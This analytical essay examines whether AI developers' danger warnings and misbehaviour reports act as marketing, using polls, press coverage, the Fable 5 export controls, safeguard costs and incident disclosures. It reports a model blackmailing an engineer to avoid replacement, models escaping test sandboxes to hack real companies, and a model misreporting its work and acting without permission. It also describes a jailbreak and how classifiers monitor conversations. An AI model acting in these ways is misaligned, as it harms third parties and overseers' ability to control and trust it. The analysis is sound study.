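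Experiments have more thoroughly tested the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three with more than 10,000 American and British participants, according to the University of Zurich. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these experiments leave open whether such warnings affect what governments fund and regulate.

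### Fear and use in opinion polls

Many Americans worry about AI, and many use it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites a Pew poll in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI, and a Gallup finding that only 22% of Generation Z felt excited. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, 89% of participants had used a chatbot, although people who take online surveys probably use more technology than average. About three-quarters of the managers surveyed by Merritt and colleagues said their teams used AI at least weekly.

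These figures come from different groups, so they can't show whether the people who worry about AI are the ones using it. But they make it unlikely that fear usually leads people to reject AI. People may worry about the technology and still use a chatbot because it is convenient or their employer expects it.

Much of the public's worry about AI has little to do with dangerous capabilities. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that extinction is a weaker theme for mobilising the public than nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If talk of extinction does little to mobilise people, it may also do little to sell them AI, though the researchers did not measure sales.

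Polls and focus groups also give some evidence on whether fear makes people defer to developers. Just Capital asked 1,000 American adults in August who should oversee AI. Only 18% chose a coalition of companies, and another 11% chose an association of industry leaders supervised by Congress. Among people who used AI every day, the figures were 29% and 18%. Trust in the industry is therefore correlated with use, but the poll can't show which causes the other. The consulting firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the message that worked with both groups argued for safety rules. One of its examples was an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Such incidents seem more likely to make people want rules for developers than to make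 them trust developers.

### What reporters did with the warnings

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, journalists repeated round-number estimates of the chance of extinction and seldom asked for evidence. He thinks companies would pay a lot for a tenth of that coverage. His complaint about the estimates is fair, because they are personal guesses, not test results a reporter could check. But he doesn't count articles, so readers can't tell how often this happened. He also considers the risk of AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure serious, and fears that the exaggeration makes people doubt it.

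Jim Naureckas of FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, is more concerned with how danger stories affect the way people judge a product. He quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who argues that talk of danger may make people hate the industry but stops them from calling its products buggy and "not all that useful". Phillips thinks the announcement made Mythos "seem like a huge deal", and that Anthropic wanted this. Hostile polls are compatible with this version of the argument, because a company can be unpopular and still look important to investors. But outside tests found that Mythos was a real advance in hacking, so it would have looked important without exaggeration.

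Nobody seems to have published a count of how reporters covered Mythos or the September warnings, or how often they quoted independent experts. Broader studies show that danger was already a common theme. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles mentioning danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT appeared, and that more of them mentioned "AI risks" without specifying any. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, found a cautionary bias in North American news. Articles that urge caution are not obviously good advertising, at least for consumers. The rise after ChatGPT also suggests that attention to danger can follow commercial success. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point against the claim that talk of extinction drives investment.

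The best evidence on whom reporters quote about AI is old and covers one newspaper. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* examined the New York Times' sources from January to March 2024, as a case study of the industry's influence on the news. It cannot show how reporters handled a technical claim about hacking two years later.

Articles on Mythos varied. The Reuters report on the banks twice cites unnamed "experts" on the model, a habit Jones dislikes. But it also cites AISI's independent test and includes Sewing's remark that his bank was not panicking and European supervisors' view that there was no great cause for concern yet. A reader would have learned that Mythos was powerful and that bankers and supervisors were fairly calm.

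Other outlets were openly sceptical. Computer Weekly published *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems*, and The Dartmouth's *Behind the Hype* asked professors to assess the model. In June, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) compared the companies' calls for a slowdown with their conduct. It noted that both were releasing new models every four to six weeks, and that OpenAI had been proposing an international authority since 2023. This is a good way to report a warning that nobody can test, because a company's past conduct is on record.

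Some of the most exaggerated claims about Mythos came from outside Anthropic. A rumour spread that it had hacked the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the rumour to comments by Senator Mark Warner about a controlled exercise in which the agency had used Mythos to probe its own networks. This was criti-hype in Lee Vinsel's original sense, since outsiders exaggerated the product's power without being paid to. The correction probably reached fewer people than the rumour. The article quotes an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, as saying that corrections usually spread less widely than false claims and may never reach the people who shared those claims.

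## What dangerous capability findings cost the developers that reported them

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for 18 days. The company had spent the previous two months warning how dangerous such models could be. Anyone making the criti-hype argument has to account for losses like this, because its fourth premise is that a developer gains more from people's responses to a danger finding than it loses from the finding.

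A developer can lose money because it published a finding, because it added safeguards, or because its executives called for slower progress. Losses from publication clearly count against the premise. Losses from safeguards are harder to classify, because a developer that privately discovers its model could help someone make a biological weapon has good reason to add filters even if it tells nobody. The capability causes that expense whether or not the developer publishes the finding. Publication may make the filters harder to relax later, since outsiders can see whether the developer keeps its word, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

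### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, on Tuesday 9 June. That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading developer's models.

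On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Soon after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The government counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

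Lutnick cited national security but gave few details. According to Cyber Security News, he relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never used that part of the law against an AI model on general sale. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

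Anthropic objected the same night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. After fuller testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration attack that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

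Officials disagreed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that they considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof and called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. A source close to Anthropic, who like the officials had a side to defend, told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it saw Fable 5 as a security threat.

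Talks in Washington stalled the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after what Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) describes as a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. In his letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's other Mythos partners waited longer.

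As a concession, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Anthropic did not say what these promises would cost or when they would end.

It also didn't say what the suspension cost in sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion for April to June, or $127 million a day. Each 1% of revenue lost over the 18 days would have come to about $23 million. The loss was probably a small share of revenue, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days and customers could go back to the older models. Many customers also weren't yet paying extra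 for Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the model as free on most subscription plans until 22 June, which covers more than half of the suspension.

The damage to customers' trust is harder to estimate. Businesses that had started to build on Fable 5 learned that the government could cut off their access in an evening. Anthropic still fared better than Herrera and Nolan feared when they wrote at the time that the controls were an existential threat to the company, given strong competition from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Its revenue grew quickly in the next quarter, and its share sale went ahead in November.

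### Did Anthropic's own warnings bring the order?

The immediate trigger for the ban was another company's report of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had published no new danger finding that week. But the gap mattered only if the capabilities behind the safeguards were dangerous, and Anthropic had been telling officials and the public since April that they were. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos largely because he feared attackers could use it against the financial system. An Ars Technica headline suggested that Anthropic "may have talked itself into" the ban.

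The order restricted only Anthropic's models, which supports this view. If Anthropic's tests were right, many models could do what Amazon had reported, and Jassy had warned Bessent about the whole industry. Yet an administration official told Axios that they did not view other models as threats to national security. Something other than the jailbreak had made officials treat Anthropic's models differently, and the company's warnings are an obvious candidate.

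Other explanations are possible, though. The government knew the model's skill firsthand because the National Security Agency (NSA) had used Mythos to probe its own networks. Officials would probably have worried about a widely available version even if Anthropic had published nothing.

Administration officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's judgement about who should have access to Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

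Relations were poor because Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over military uses of Anthropic's models, an issue unrelated to hacking. The Decoder reports one source's view that the order had more to do with the relationship than with the security risk. Officials complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic had handled the release, and Anthropic had ignored an earlier request to withdraw the model.

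In September, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. That rating was a more formal danger finding than anything Anthropic had published about Fable 5, yet the government does not appear to have imposed a similar order. A frightening finding is therefore not enough to bring export controls. The comparison is loose, because the government and the developers had by then spent three months working out how to handle such releases.

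Anthropic's findings probably contributed to the order, mainly by giving officials reason to treat any gap in the filters as an emergency, though they did not prompt it directly. The order might well have come without them, given what the NSA knew first-hand and how badly the two sides were getting on.

### Filters, from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.2

Safeguards have cost Anthropic money for longer than the export controls did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that turn to dangerous topics.

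Earlier in 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a prototype classifier system added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic's researchers have since found designs that need much less computing power, so it probably matters less now than blocked requests. Those were rare for Opus 4 because its filters covered a narrow range of topics.

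The filters on Fable 5 were far broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful biology can look alike (making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against), and Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could tell them apart well enough, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A weaker Opus model answered them instead, even when someone only wanted help understanding a lab result.

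Anthropic estimated that such switches affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden fell unevenly, since a biologist could have triggered the filter all day and a lawyer might never have done so. In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic had therefore reported a biological skill that it would not yet sell to the drug makers who most wanted it. It has since set up a programme that gives vetted life scientists looser filters.

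Security professionals had a similar problem, since finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but users objected strongly enough that the company made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026).

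The filters have become more precise. An update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considered the new safeguards just as robust. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

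The two updates together may have removed about nine-tenths of the original biology blocks. The August update left 15% of them, and the other update left 60% of those, or 9% of the original number. This assumes that Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests as often as Fable 5 did after the August update. A larger share of the remaining blocks probably affects professionals, because Anthropic first exempted everyday health and education questions. Fable 5.2 still refuses most biology research tasks.

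Whether the filters reduced Anthropic's revenue depends on what the company would have done without them. If it would have sold an unfiltered Fable 5 to everyone, the filters lost it some customers among biologists and security testers. But Anthropic says it would have held the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. If so, the crude filters increased revenue, because they let the company sell to everyone else in the meantime.

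### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic's least popular safeguard was a rule that, from 9 June, it would keep customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, with no exceptions. Before Fable 5, it had agreed with many business customers to delete both immediately. Anthropic reasoned that a skilled attacker can split an operation into innocent-looking pieces across several sessions and accounts, so a monitoring system has to look at them together.

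Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to control who holds their clients' information, and some could not accept the rule. Microsoft stopped its own employees from choosing Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but continued to offer the model to customers, according to Telecom Live's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable*. Anthropic had expected resistance, and wrote in its 12 June statement that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

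OpenAI saw a chance to compete with Anthropic, which was requiring data logs. On 19 August, OpenAI announced a system that it said would let it detect misuse of its most advanced models without keeping business customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from business customers.

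Anthropic's replacement keeps the records in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems send warning signs to the customer's own staff. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's work on the design with more than 100 companies. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5 without data retention until the system was ready.

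The rule was in force for about 12 weeks, and nobody could use Fable 5 for more than two of them. Mowshowitz lists the rule among several reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, including that customers had disliked some of its Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and the summer may have been a slow season. The rule could still have been expensive, because each percentage point of growth that Anthropic missed that quarter was worth about $116 million, several times the likely loss from a 1% fall in revenue during the export controls.

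Of the costs of Anthropic's safeguards, this one has the best evidence of lost business, because named customers changed their behaviour and a competitor adjusted its product to attract them. But the customers were objecting to the storage of their data, and would have objected just as much if Anthropic had published nothing about the model's dangers.

### Calls for a slowdown and political backlash

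On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but several executives publicly supporting the same policy does not by itself prove an agreement.

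Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety, so he knew that antitrust law could be a problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought developers did not need to wait for a waiver to do such work. The antitrust suit may never cost the companies more than lawyers' fees, and it has little to do with dangerous capability findings, because a developer can publish alarming test results without asking anyone to slow down. Google and SpaceX are also defendants, although Anthropic and OpenAI issued most of the prominent warnings.

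Warnings can hurt a developer whether officials believe them or think they are a ploy. Anthropic's warnings had made it political enemies well before the export controls. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" because he thought it supported regulation for its own benefit. Eight months later the same administration restricted Anthropic's models as a danger to national security.

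Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus to expect more political trouble. Nolan reports that it warned its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. This is Anthropic's clearest statement about losing customers over politics, but the dispute began with the limits it put on military use of its models, so the warning isn't evidence of whether reporting dangerous capabilities hurts a developer.

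Nolan also lists nationalisation as a political risk, and it is more closely connected with dangerous capability findings. A government has more reason to take control of a company if it believes the company's product is as powerful as a weapon. Investors who accept Anthropic's account of what its models can do should worry somewhat more about nationalisation, although nothing suggests that a takeover is close.

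### Costs that a developer chose

Critics can reply that a warning is more persuasive, and so a better advertisement, when it harms the developer that issues it. If a company turns away biologists and irritates banks to keep its safeguards in place, outsiders may conclude that it believes what it says about the danger. Some customers may then trust it more, and some investors may decide that the model is as strong as the warning implies.

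This reasoning applies only to losses that the developer expected and accepted. Anthropic accepted the biology filters, which it knew would frustrate legitimate users, and the retention rule, whose drawbacks it acknowledged within days of launch. It did not accept the export controls in advance. It had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the release, and when the government issued the order, Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. An unexpected loss in June cannot show that Anthropic was willing to accept losses for its warnings in April.

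Even the losses that Anthropic chose to accept are better evidence of its sincerity than of its model's strength. A developer with a weak model could block biology questions, or withhold the model altogether, and lose very little.

Anthropic gave up the retention rule two weeks after a rival offered customers an alternative. It may have found a cheaper way to get the same protection, as it says, or it may have been willing to lose only a limited amount of business for safety, or both.

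The export controls made publishing a finding riskier. By the time OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it had seen the government pull a competitor's model off the market in a single evening, so it had reason to fear similar treatment. It published the rating anyway, which is modest evidence that it did not see the rating purely as a sales tool. However, OpenAI may have felt safe because it got on better with the administration.

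The order may also have advertised Fable 5. A government's decision to keep a model from foreigners is a strong endorsement of its power, and Sacks wrote that weekend that the administration valued Anthropic's "technical capabilities". The order also brought Fable 5 to the attention of customers who had never heard of it. No published sales figures show whether this brought in business, and customers abroad could just as easily have looked for a supplier that Washington was less likely to cut off.

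### Weighing the costs against possible gains

The table lists the main costs and how closely each is connected with a published danger finding.

| Cost | Immediate cause | Duration | Connection with a published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 offline for all users | Export order after Amazon's report | 18 days | Partial, since officials also had their own evidence and a quarrel with Anthropic |
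| Biology and security requests blocked | Anthropic's filters | From 9 June, shrinking since August | Weak, since the capability was reason enough for filters |
| Businesses refusing data retention | Anthropic's monitoring rule | About 12 weeks | Weak, for the same reason |
| Delays to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical rating | Not disclosed | Moderate, since OpenAI's published framework ties the rating to stronger safeguards |
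| Antitrust suit | Executives' statements on slowing down | Since 18 September | Very weak |

The possible gains, such as the banks' rush to get Mythos, are just as hard to attribute to the warning. Only the extra interest that the warning created counts as a gain, and nobody has measured it.

Anthropic's size makes the comparison harder still. In June investors valued the company at $965 billion, so a warning that raised its value by 0.1% would have been worth $965 million to shareholders, more than 40% of the company's revenue for the 18 days of the suspension. An effect far too small for any researcher to detect could have offset most of the lost sales described in this section. A loss of trust that lowered Anthropic's value by 0.1% would have cost shareholders just as much and been just as hard to detect.

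## Reports of misbehaving models as a test of the argument

In a misbehaviour report, a developer discloses that its model deceived people, exceeded its instructions or acted harmfully on its own. A security team may pay for a model that can break into networks, but it is hard to see who would pay for one that lies to the people running it. If developers published only what helped them sell, misbehaviour reports should be rare, worded so mildly that buyers overlook the defect, or presented as proof of the model's intelligence.

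### The blackmail test of May 2025

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan, and did so in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement, and wrote that such extreme behaviour was rare and hard to provoke, though more common than in its earlier models.

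In the launch announcement, Anthropic called Opus 4 the world's best coding model and advertised good behaviour to customers, saying that the new models were 65% less likely than an earlier one to cheat on tasks by taking shortcuts. The announcement didn't mention blackmail, which Anthropic described in a system card of more than 100 pages, where reporters soon found it.

The report did not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. The company's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August, so few customers can have left because of the report, although a good coding model would have sold well anyway. In June Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers and found that its rivals' models also resorted to blackmail. This spread the blame, but it also made Opus 4 look less unusual, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted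 people to admire the model for its cunning.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 models attacked real companies, whereas the blackmail victim was fictional. During an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, the models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the intruder out after two days. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and told law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

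By then the attack was public, so OpenAI could decide only when and how to describe its own part. It called the incident "unprecedented", said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by The National (2026), said that if he had committed a computer crime, his press release "would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". But the company did not make the most of the attention. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a round table two days after the announcement, saying that the company was still investigating.

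OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the access. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, a week after starting the review.

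Anthropic did much less than OpenAI to make its models sound impressive. It wrote that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. As a result, they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

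That explanation was convenient for Anthropic, because a test's configuration is easier to fix than a model's behaviour. But Anthropic also reported facts that fit it poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation and published software that ran on 15 real systems. Only the newest model, an internal one, stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic drew attention to this improvement but warned that three incidents were too few to establish a trend.

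Both companies lost research time. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. Most of this disruption came from the break-ins rather than from disclosing them, since a developer that told nobody would still have had to repair its test systems. Disclosure mainly brought legal risk and bad publicity, and OpenAI would probably have faced some of both anyway once Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement.

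### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex that October. The article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

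OpenAI could probably have postponed the model without giving a reason, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the Journal an interview. The company confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Jain mildly described the model's lapses in honesty as a problem with "how it communicates back to the user", in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

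The news also included some praise for the model. Zeff reports that it was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and that OpenAI expected future models to be more capable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, predicted that people would accuse OpenAI of trying to "juice investor and public interest", but he thought they would be wrong. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

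The loss was probably modest. People who promise online to switch often don't, GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But shelving a finished model shortly before launch is a larger sacrifice than publishing an awkward paragraph in a system card, and Zeff calls it rare for a major developer.

### Does a scheming machine sound powerful?

Critics can reply that misbehaviour is impressive too. Misleading people requires keeping track of what they know, and escaping from a test requires planning. A report that a model schemed therefore suggests that the model is intelligent, and may even suggest that it has a will of its own.

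The phrase "going rogue", which many journalists used in July, encourages this reading. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought it might confuse people about what AI can do, and that it shifted the blame from the company to the model. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, also thought the metaphor misleading, because the models had exceeded limits that somebody should have set for them. The companies' own explanations were less dramatic. OpenAI's technical report on the incident called the models' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

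Some coverage did treat the break-ins as evidence that the models were powerful. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) said the incident showed that models were becoming more capable of complex cyber operations. Veiga's Associated Press report, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), connected the July incidents with fears about AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks, though it noted that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

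Others found the marketing theory absurd. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it was not a PR stunt"; Weiß, 2026) quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles wrote that a product that sometimes commits crimes "is obviously not a marketing pitch". Newport accused the companies of "bragging" about dangerous tools, but in the same essay he said they were acting "outside market interest", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bragging increases sales.

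The Hugging Face break-in is a poor test of the critics' reply because it involved a valuable skill as well as a defect. The models found a previously unknown flaw to escape, and a reader could admire that while deploring everything else. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra are a better test because a model needs no special skill to misreport its work or fail to ask permission. The most impressive claims in that story were about writing and long tasks, and OpenAI could have made those claims by releasing the model.

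The experiment by Hou and colleagues is also slight evidence against the reply. Its excerpts included the blackmail test, but its readers became no more convinced that AI could match people.

### What business buyers pay for

A business that lets a model act on its own has to consider what the model's mistakes will cost. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 tasks a month and saves $50 on each, or $500,000. If the model exceeds its instructions once in 1,000 tasks and each incident costs $20,000 to fix, the incidents cost $200,000 and the company nets $300,000. A more capable model might save $60 a task but exceed its instructions twice as often. The company would then save $600,000, lose $400,000 and net $200,000. On these invented figures, it should pay less for the more capable model.

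If the developer can correct the bad behaviour later, the company's long-run value depends more on the extra savings than on this year's incidents. A misbehaviour report could therefore put off customers but still encourage investors who believe the defect is temporary.

Developers' advertising is the best evidence of what business customers want. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it likewise reported fewer escapes from test environments, alongside better results at finding bugs (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls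 Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Jackson quotes a less flattering finding from AISI, published on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be right. But if OpenAI exaggerated in its launch claim, it made Astra sound more obedient than it was, which suggests OpenAI expected obedience to sell.

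There is little direct evidence from customers, and no published survey seems to have asked businesses whether a misbehaviour report made them change suppliers. The users who promised to leave OpenAI in September were objecting to the delay, so they apparently cared more about getting a better model soon than about getting a well-behaved one. They may not be typical of companies that would have to pay for a model's mistakes.

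### Other reasons to publish

Legal duties may partly explain why developers publish these reports. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty for the most capable models. Neither law applied when Anthropic described the blackmail test. Both mainly require reports to officials, so they don't fully explain the detailed public accounts of the July break-ins. Anthropic also had a legal reason not to hide the incidents from investors, because it was preparing to sell shares.

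A developer may also expect somebody else to reveal the misbehaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later described Mythos 5's conduct in that evaluation as severe. Employees can also talk to reporters, so keeping an incident secret is risky even when the victim hasn't noticed it.

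Disclosure can also help other developers find the same problem. Anthropic would probably not have searched its records in July if OpenAI had said nothing, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into might never have found out. Many people at these companies were also worried. Fortune (2026) reports that after the OpenAI escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

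These explanations predict different things.

| Reason to publish | What would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Developers volunteer incidents nobody else knows about, stress the skill involved and put them on launch pages | OpenAI stressed skill in July, but both companies' launches promoted good behaviour |
| Legal duty | Reports begin when a law applies and contain little more than it requires | The blackmail report came before the laws applied |
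| Fear of exposure | Reports follow discovery by outsiders, and other incidents stay private | Fits OpenAI's July report better than Anthropic's |
| Safety research | Reports help others find the same fault and include dull mistakes | Anthropic described its own configuration error and released details that other developers could use |

A company can have several reasons for publishing one report. OpenAI's July statement looks like a disclosure it could hardly avoid, with some advertising added. Anthropic's July report is harder to explain as advertising because it played down the models' skill, and so is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept a product off the market.

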